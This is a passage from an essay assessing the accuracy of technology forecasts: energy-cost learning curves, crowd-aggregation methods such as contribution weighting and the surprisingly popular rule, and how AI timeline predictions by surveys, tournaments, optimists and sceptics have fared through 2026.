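Here $C$ is the cost of a unit, $x$ is the number produced so far, and $a$ and $b$ are estimated from past data. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings cut it by 89%. The main alternative is a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies, using only data up to a past date to predict later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

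*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares expert forecasts and forecasts from four versions of the two laws with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies. The experts had given ranges of likely future costs in surveys, and the formulas were applied to the data available at the time. The forecasts were made at most ten years before 2019.

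The formulas forecast costs better than the experts did. Their ranges, which were supposed to contain the true cost 90% of the time, did so much more often than the experts' ranges. Their middle estimates were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's summary of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But both approaches' middle estimates were too high for five of the six, because costs fell faster than the experts expected or past trends implied.

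Six technologies is a small sample, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that formulas usually beat experts. The energy technologies were also related, so one shift in policy or supply could have made several of them cheaper at once. Formulas also need a production history, which a new invention doesn't have.

Experts also underestimated how fast the cost of wind power would fall. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues, in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, repeated a 2015 survey of wind experts in 2020. Costs had fallen far more in those five years than the first survey predicted, and the experts now expected costs in 2050 to be half what they had forecast in 2015. A dissenter who had predicted lower costs than the experts did in 2015 would have been more accurate.

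A later test suggests that experts do better when asked an easier question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much each unit had to be customised. The researchers then converted the ratings into a rate of cost reduction, based on what had happened to similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, the resulting ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is promising, but wide ranges easily overlap actual costs, and the researchers already knew how those three technologies had turned out.

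### Judgement or trend?

Lovins beat the official forecasters by rejecting a trend. He rejected trends on principle, and in a passage quoted in *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy* he complains that "extrapolations have fixed structure and no limits". The solar optimists beat the official forecasters by accepting a trend, and applying Lovins's principle to solar power in 2013 would have led to the IEA's mistake.

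I'd give Lovins more credit for judgement than the solar optimists. Lovins had a specific reason to expect the energy trend to end, which most experts had heard and dismissed. Someone who expected solar to keep growing in 2015 only had to believe the published figures. That still took some independence, since most professional forecasters had the same figures and drew a different conclusion.

In both cases, a forecaster who looked at what each technology cost, and whether that cost was actually falling, would have been right. New reactors were expensive and not getting cheaper, saving energy was cheap, and solar panels were getting cheaper every year. Forecasters who merely assumed costs would fall did badly. In the 1960s, as Craig and colleagues describe, the US Atomic Energy Commission based its hopes for nuclear power on optimistic cost projections that never came true.

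In 1997 Daimler-Benz expected to be making 100,000 fuel-cell engines a year for hydrogen cars by 2005. Nearly thirty years later, there are only around 100,000 fuel-cell vehicles in total on the world's roads. Jeremy Rifkin's 2002 book *The Hydrogen Economy* predicted that hydrogen would replace oil, and it hasn't.

Bolder claims about fusion have failed. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved fusion in a jar at room temperature, but other laboratories couldn't reproduce their result. In 2014 a team at the aerospace company Lockheed Martin said it could have a prototype of a truck-sized fusion reactor in five years and a working product in ten, but neither has appeared.

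Sceptics of official energy forecasts have been wrong too. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère argued that production of conventional oil would start to fall within about ten years. They were partly right about conventional oil, whose production has grown little since the mid-2000s, but American companies learned to extract oil from shale and total oil production rose to new records.

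Even Lovins has a mixed record. His 2003 paper *Twenty Hydrogen Myths* defended the case for a hydrogen economy against its critics, who have so far been right.

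## Experiments on forecasters who depart from the crowd

Official energy forecasts give a clear consensus, but few outsiders published rival figures, and people remember Lovins partly because he was right. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by asking many people the same questions and keeping every answer, including the bold guesses that failed.

### Why the average usually wins

Suppose 20% of households will adopt a device. One forecaster predicts 10% and another predicts 34%, so they miss by 10 and 14 points. Their average, 22%, misses by only 2 because one guess was too low and the other too high. If they had predicted 26% and 34%, their average would have missed by 10 points, the same as the average of their individual misses (6 and 14). *Forecasting* explains that the error of an average forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts, and is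 smaller whenever those forecasts fall on both sides of the truth.

With squared errors the gain has an exact size. If $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the forecasts, $\bar f$ is their average and $r$ is the result, then

$$(\bar f - r)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - r)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree. For the forecasts of 10% and 34%, the result is 148 − 144 = 4, which is the square of the average forecast's 2-point error. Disagreement therefore makes a crowd more accurate, provided the people who disagree aren't too inaccurate.

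In the classic example of an accurate crowd, about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox at a county fair. The statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1% of the truth, according to *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (2019). But the example is famous because the crowd did so well, so it is a poor guide to how well crowds usually do.

DellaVigna and Pope (2016) ran a better test in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 conditions, such as a cash bonus or a donation to charity. They then showed 208 academics the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average. The average of their forecasts missed by 93 points, about 5% of a typical score, and was more accurate than 96% of the academics.

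On a typical single condition, however, 37% of the academics beat the average forecast. Only about eight of the 208 beat it over all 15 forecasts, so beating the consensus once is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

The choice of expert mattered little. Academics with more citations were, if anything, slightly less accurate, and having published on the subject made no difference. Averaging five academics' forecasts cut the error from 169 points to 114, averaging 20 cut it to 99, and averaging all 208 cut it to 93. The academics shared most of the remaining error, so averaging couldn't remove it.

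*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) covers more than ten thousand contests in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters. The crowd's average error was around 20%, compared with 15% for the best forecaster in each contest and 31% for a standard formula that extends past values. The paper concludes that the crowd's performance hardly justifies the fuss about its wisdom. That seems harsh, because nobody knows who the best forecaster is until the result is in.

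### Does distance from the crowd predict accuracy?

The best data come from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) studied 515 volunteers who had worked alone, using 481 questions mainly about politics and economics. They measured the squared gap between each person's probability and the crowd's. To keep the test fair, they randomly split each person's questions into two halves and compared the gap on one half with the Brier score on the other.

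| Measure of the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecast on each question | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Knowledge of politics | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |

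Forecasters who stayed close to the crowd were clearly more accurate, and only a forecaster's own record predicted accuracy better. Closeness can also be scored as soon as a few people have answered, before anyone knows the outcome. But a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about 36% of the variation between forecasters. In an earlier study that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, researchers compared pairs of forecasters after 30 questions. The one closer to the crowd was more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance.

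These results are about people who are habitually far from the crowd. Many of them were probably careless or badly informed, and we can learn little from their errors about someone who usually agrees with the crowd but rejects its view on one subject for a good reason. The best forecasters in the data also departed from the crowd, giving first answers that were close to the crowd's but more confident, much like saying 85% when the crowd says 75%.

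*The Wisdom of Many in Few* describes a cleaner experiment, in which 175 people forecast the same 11 events five times each, on the same dates. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that forecasters' closeness to the crowd on some events had a correlation of 0.44 with their accuracy on the others. Closeness was slightly better at identifying bad forecasters than good ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that such scores may overlook accurate people with unusual views.

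One study scored people by how much they improved on the consensus. Those who compared the question with similar past cases in their written reasons did better (correlations of 0.18 and 0.32), while those who wrote more about the future did slightly worse. Odlyzko's work on internet traffic fits this pattern.

A dissenter can also be right about the direction of the crowd's error and still do worse than the crowd. The dissenter does better only if the outcome is closer to the dissenter's forecast than to the crowd's. In the earlier example of a 20% consensus and a 70% dissent, the outcome had to be above 45%. Electric car adoption was closer to the IEA's forecast than to Tony Seba's.

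### Contribution weights

A tournament organiser can improve on the plain average of a crowd's forecasts by choosing the crowd's members. The Good Judgment Project invited the most accurate 2% of each season's forecasters to work together as "superforecasters" the following season. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that small elite crowds beat larger ones in a multi-year competition. A forecaster who beats a general crowd may therefore still do worse than an elite crowd.

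Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, looked for people who make the crowd better instead of people who are accurate on their own. Their method has four steps:

1. Average everyone's probabilities on a question and score the average after the outcome is known.
2. Take one person out, average the rest, and score that.
3. Average the difference over all the questions that person answered. This is the person's contribution, and it is positive if the crowd does worse without them.
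4. Drop everyone whose contribution isn't positive, and weight the others' future forecasts in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose nine people give an event a 20% chance and a tenth gives it 70%. The average is 25%. If the event happens, the average has a Brier score of 0.56 (lower is better), compared with 0.64 without the tenth person. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.06 with the tenth person and 0.04 without. Including the dissenter makes the average more accurate if such events happen more than 22.5% of the time, but the dissenter is more accurate than the others only if they happen more than 45% of the time. Between those rates, the dissenter is the least accurate forecaster in the group but still improves its average.

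The same effect appears in forecasts of electric cars. If nine forecasters had put the 2025 share at 5%, roughly what the IEA's 2016 forecast implied, and Seba had joined them with 100%, the average would have been 14.5%. That is about 10 points below the actual share, half the error of the nine alone.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on volunteers who forecast 104 current events on a public website. Of the 1,233 volunteers, 420 had answered at least ten questions, and about 220 of those had positive contributions. The researchers calculated the weights for each event from all the other events. The table shows their scores converted to Brier scores.

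| How the forecasts were combined | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 0.135 |
| All 420, equal weights | 0.163 |
| The top 220, weighted by their own past scores | 0.199 |
| All 420, weighted by their own past scores | 0.227 |

Contribution weights cut the error by 28% compared with the plain average, while weighting people by their own past scores increased it. Budescu and Chen partly blame the problem Denrell and Fang identified, that one or two extreme predictions can distort a person's record. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so some may have earned good scores by picking easy ones. Contribution weights are less open to this because they compare each person with the crowd on the same question.

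A stricter test used 90 later events and based the weights only on events already settled. The error fell by 39%, and the weighted forecast beat the plain average on 71 of the 90. It did worse on the 16 economic questions. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the weights to a multi-year geopolitical tournament. In slides for the Good Judgment Project, Chen concluded that the method works best when the crowd already includes people with expertise.

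The gains were much smaller among professional economists whom the European Central Bank surveyed from 1999 to 2011. Contribution weights cut the error of inflation forecasts by 7%. For economic growth, the weights made little difference, and both the weighted and unweighted forecasts did worse than giving every possible range the same probability.

Budescu and Chen also looked at 76 economists who had made at least ten inflation forecasts. Fifteen of them scored poorly individually but improved the crowd's forecasts on average, like the dissenter in the example. Some of the fifteen helped the crowd early and hurt it later, and others did the reverse.

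### The surprisingly popular answer

Contribution weights need a run of past questions with known answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that works on a single question with no track record:

1. Ask everyone for an answer, yes or no.
2. Ask everyone what percentage of the others will say yes.
3. Average those predictions.
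4. If more people said yes than the group predicted, choose yes. If fewer did, choose no.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and those who know this also expect most people to get it wrong. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes when it isn't. Nobody is sure which is the case, so their predictions of the yes vote average somewhere in between, perhaps 75%. Only 60% say yes, fewer than predicted, so the rule picks no. Majority voting gets this wrong, and weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, since people who say yes are about as confident as those who say no.

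Across 490 questions, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted an even split of votes, which gave the rule little information beyond the votes themselves.

The questions on art prices are the most relevant to new technology. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to choose price ranges for 20th-century works. Each professional allowed for the fact that works worth more than $30,000 are rare, so the vote counted that fact many times. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. A panel judging inventions may make the same mistake, because every member knows that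 most inventions fail.

The rule can't be applied to the historical cases, because nobody asked the telegraph experts of 1874 how they thought their colleagues would answer. It could also favor a wrong technology forecast. If 30% of a panel believed the same mistaken article and the others didn't know about it, the mistake would be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues accept that the answer best supported by the evidence may be wrong if the evidence is misleading. All their questions already had answers, whereas some of the evidence about a technology's future doesn't exist yet.

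### Bold analysts

Clement and Tse found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, which seems to contradict the tournament results. Part of the explanation is that the analysts who made bold forecasts tended to have been more accurate before, to have more experience, to work for larger brokerages and to follow fewer industries.

The tournament volunteers in Atanasov and Himmelstein's data answered alone, so someone far from the crowd had often just made a bad estimate. Analysts, by contrast, can see each other's published forecasts and have reputations to protect. An analyst with no new information can stay near the others, so a forecast far from theirs is more likely to reflect real information. Analysts' bold forecasts may also be more accurate partly because they include news that the older forecasts in the consensus lack.

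Technology experts who publish their views are more like the analysts than the volunteers, which is a point in favour of dissenters with good records. But people soon notice a bad analyst, and they may never notice that an expert was wrong about the next thirty years.

### When one wild guess spoils the average

Averaging can also fail because of a few extreme errors. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels, with 698 experts in total, who estimated 586 quantities in their own fields that researchers could check. The average of a panel's estimates was barely more accurate than a randomly chosen expert's estimate, and larger panels tended to have larger errors. In a 2026 follow-up, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke argues against ever averaging single-number estimates.

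This doesn't contradict the arithmetic at the start of the section, which guarantees only that the average is no worse than its typical member. Suppose that one expert in ten gives an estimate a million times too high, and the rest are about right. A panel of three has a 27% chance of including such an expert, and a panel of twenty has an 88% chance. One such estimate makes either panel's average far too high, so the larger panel usually does worse. The median would almost always be about right.

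Cooke's evidence that using more experts does harm is weaker than the evidence about extreme errors, because it compares different panels working on different subjects, and Cooke describes none of the relationships as strong. The extreme errors include one estimate that was wrong by a factor of about a hundred million, which has a huge effect on any average that includes it.

The remedy is to ask for ranges. Cooke's experts each gave a central estimate and limits that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the truth. These ranges can be pooled by averaging the probabilities the experts give to each possible value, then taking the middle of the combined distribution. In a panel of ten, an expert with an extreme estimate then contributes only a tenth of the probability and can't move the result far. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) compared these methods on 49 panels in *Expert forecasting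 with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. By Cooke's account, averaging the central estimates gave a typical error of about 1,470 times the true value. Pooling the ranges with equal weights reduced it to 3.8 times, and giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2 times.

Forecasts of the share of households that will adopt a technology can't exceed 100%, which limits how extreme they can be. Forecasts of sales, costs and dates have no such limit, which is a good reason to define the consensus by a median, as the RAND panels did.

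### Finding an error that everyone shares

Agreement among experts is not evidence that they are right. In Cooke's panels, the correlation between experts in where the truth fell within their ranges averaged 0.39, so they tended to be wrong in the same direction. If each expert's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ experts has an error variance of

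$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If $\rho$, the correlation between experts' errors, is roughly 0.39, averaging ten experts cuts the variance to 45% of one expert's, and averaging a thousand cuts it only to 39%. If the errors were independent, averaging ten would cut it to 10%. Cooke also found that experts who agreed with the panel were more accurate only in panels that were accurate as a whole. Where most of the panel was wrong, those who agreed with it were wrong too, which is almost true by definition.

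Researchers can detect a shared error if it recurs and outcomes are known regularly. For example, anyone scoring the IEA's solar projections against Greenpeace's and BNEF's could have spotted the error within a few years, and contribution weights would have moved towards those outsiders automatically. The surprisingly popular rule can find a shared error sooner, but only if some members of the panel already have the evidence and know that others don't. Neither method helps if nobody has the evidence.

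The experiments also cover much shorter periods than most technology forecasts. Half of the tournament questions in Atanasov and Himmelstein's data closed within 81 days. Even over a few years, skill was less stable than the 0.74 in the table suggests, because the correlation between a person's results in one season and the next was only about 0.45. In a 2005 study of political experts by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones. That is some evidence that skill carries over to longer periods, though the questions were about politics rather than technology adoption.

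Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest using closeness to the crowd to score forecasts on questions that won't have answers for up to a hundred years, such as those in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. This would identify careful forecasters immediately, but it would also give lower scores to anyone who correctly disagreed with the crowd.

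## How dissenting AI forecasts have fared

Forecasters have made many smaller predictions about AI with dates attached, and enough of those dates have passed to compare optimists and sceptics with the consensus of their time. It is too early to score the most debated forecasts, which are about when machines will match humans at everything.

### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers have answered much the same questions several times since 2016, so their answers show the consensus at different dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, which had 2,778 respondents in autumn 2023. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone used them. The 2019 row comes from a separate survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which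 used a slightly looser definition.

| Survey | Year with a 10% chance | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2019 | – | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

The 50% date hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in little more than a year, after the release of ChatGPT. Among people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for that to mean much.

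These dates depend on the wording of the question and the method of analysis. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task, and their combined answer was 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer was 2057. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation, and the result was 2116, although a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) adds that the result depends on how the analyst fits a curve to each answer and combines the curves. A forecast of 2040 made in 2023 was therefore not really a dissent from the researchers, though a forecast of 2029 clearly was.

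No later wave of the survey has replaced these figures. In a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", but an April review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still relies on the 2023 survey.

The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks. They gave it an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's AI model Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the proof that month. The survey asked for a solution "without more input from humans",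 and Alpöge guided the approach, so a strict scorer might not count the question as resolved. Even so, the respondents' date looks about twenty years too late.

The early consensus may have erred in the other direction on easier tasks, by predicting them too early. In 2016, researchers predicted when AI would achieve 18 tasks, and later respondents gave a later year for 15 of them.

### The 2022 tournament

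The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They made their forecasts between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament compares the two groups. This is how much probability each gave to what AI actually did:

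| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, in July 2025. Both groups had thought this unlikely. The experts' forecast of 8.6% earns a Brier score of 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible, and the other group's forecast of 2.3% earns 0.95.

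Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so general optimism about technology would have helped a forecaster very little.

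Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat a no-change forecast or a trend extrapolation, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat the no-change forecast, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

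Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, both for AI and for the other risks. It therefore did not show whose long-run views to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. The accuracy score covers carbon capture and bioweapons as well as AI, so it is an imprecise measure of judgement about AI.

In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried it would, and had them debate for eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together, but the best one they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

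The sceptics and the worried participants hardly disagreed about AI's future abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about AI's consequences. The median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried participants.

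### Optimists with dates

Some of the most famous optimistic forecasts are still open, and others have expired.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Wrong by at least 41 years |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2011 | A 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |
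| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within six months | About a year late at Anthropic |

Kurzweil and Legg were far from the consensus when they made their forecasts. In 2011 the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at a conference on machine intelligence, and the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, 22 years after Legg's. In 2002 Kurzweil backed his forecast with a $20,000 bet against Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Expert opinion has since moved towards both men's forecasts, which is mildly encouraging for them but doesn't show that they are right.

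Amodei did not make clear whose code his forecast covered. At his own company, Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Infobae, reporting on an Anthropic securities filing, put the share above 90% that September. This timing error is small compared with those in forecasts about the electric light, but Anthropic is one of the companies where AI writes the most code.

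In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for two decades, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compared odds on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky expected AI's abilities to arrive in sudden jumps, while Christiano expected steadier progress. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. It happened, which gives Christiano a Brier score of about 0.85 on the question and Yudkowsky at most about 0.71, where lower is better. Yudkowsky did better, but both thought the event unlikely. Since he gave it at least about twice Christiano's probability, the result favors his view by at least a factor of about two, which may be too little to persuade someone who strongly favored Christiano's.

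In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed year-by-year forecast. It anticipated training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, models that work through problems in steps, and a struggle over access to chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy highly, although that blog's writer, Scott Alexander, was Kokotajlo's co-author by then. The essay predicted some advances too late. It had AI matching expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in 2022. Its biggest error was probably expecting propaganda to become much more powerful and split the internet into hostile camps.

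Another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as wrong, which was that freely downloadable models would fall away.

These forecasters are easy to remember because their forecasts were bold and some did well. Less selective lists of forecasts have a lower success rate. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has made about ten predictions a year since 2018 and grades them itself. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

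### Sceptics with dates

The sceptics' clearest failures came when they named something in particular that AI could not do.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no language model would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought even a future "GPT-5000" wouldn't, because nobody writes such things down. ChatGPT could answer questions like this by the end of that year. LeCun's wider argument, that text is a poor source for learning how the physical world works, could still be right about robots. In January 2025 he also forecast that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system.

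The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets when he gave ChatGPT one of his exams in January 2023, and it got a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, that no AI would get an A on at least five of six such exams by January 2029. GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A on the same exam. Enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, but "GPT-4 is the wolf," Caplan wrote. He lost the bet using the same cautious method that had won the others, because he overlooked how fast the grades were improving.

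Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all recent AI, including the results in the tournament table. If the title was a forecast, it was wrong. But Marcus's main complaint was about reliability, and language models still state falsehoods with confidence. His short-range forecasts have done better. At the start of 2025 he correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive that year and that profits from AI models would stay small or non-existent. Hardly any researchers expected human-level AI in 2025, though, so on that point he disagreed with people like Musk but agreed with the consensus.

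Marcus has a larger bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. It lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-class discovery, and Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight by the end of 2027. One task is converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in such a form, so Marcus may already have lost that task.

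In 2018 Rodney Brooks, whose forecasts about cars were mostly too early, also predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published the key paper. Brooks counts this as correct, because language models took off in 2023 and the paper behind them dates from June 2017, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. He got the date right, but he had described the next big thing in his 2018 table as "beyond deep learning", and language models are a form of deep learning that made the approach more successful.

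### Two rival forecasts from 2025

In April 2025, two groups published conflicting accounts of the next few years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an AI company that automates its own programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity had, even if its abilities improved quickly.

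It is unclear which date to judge *AI 2027* by. Its writers said 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later because they thought a long delay was possible and a much earlier arrival was not. Kokotajlo's median has also moved. The table tracks it using the Astral Codex Ten blog post and his group's updates: *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

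| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 2027 | AI rapidly improving itself |
| April 2025 | 2028 | The same |
| February 2026 | 2029 | AI does all of a company's coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | The same |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | AI better than the best human AI researchers |
| November 2026 | 2027 | The same |

The forecasts concern different milestones, and the last is harder to reach than the coding one, so the return to 2027 is a larger shift than it looks. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group then expected superintelligence around 2034. A reader who saw only that month's forecast would have thought the optimists were giving up.

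The group's grades for its own scenario have improved over the same period. In February 2026 it found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion, but scores on a test of fixing software bugs had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the forecast 85%. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. It also listed as misses that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and that a poll of how much Americans worry about technology had barely moved. One of the scenario's writers has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts.

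In November METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. In August they had put it well behind, so either AI's contribution grew very quickly or the measure is unreliable.

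Progress on other measures still lags the scenario. A version of the group's model that matched the scenario's speed projected that AI would complete three-week programming tasks (120 working hours) with 80% success by the end of 2026. By May, the longest tasks METR had measured at that success rate took just over three hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings.

Researchers expected a smaller speed-up than the one in the scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, or three times the usual pace. Even assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, they put the chance at 18%. METR's central estimate for one company is twice the usual pace, and nobody knows yet whether that will last.

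### Ability and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to score than *AI 2027* because it gives few dates. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between what AI can do, what AI products can do, and how many people and firms use those products. They cite Paul David's history of the electric motor, which took about forty years to supply half of factory power. They make one clear claim about AI's abilities, that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, but they give no year for it.

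Figures for 2026 give their view some support. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December. Gallup found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's August survey, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same as before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the past two years' range.

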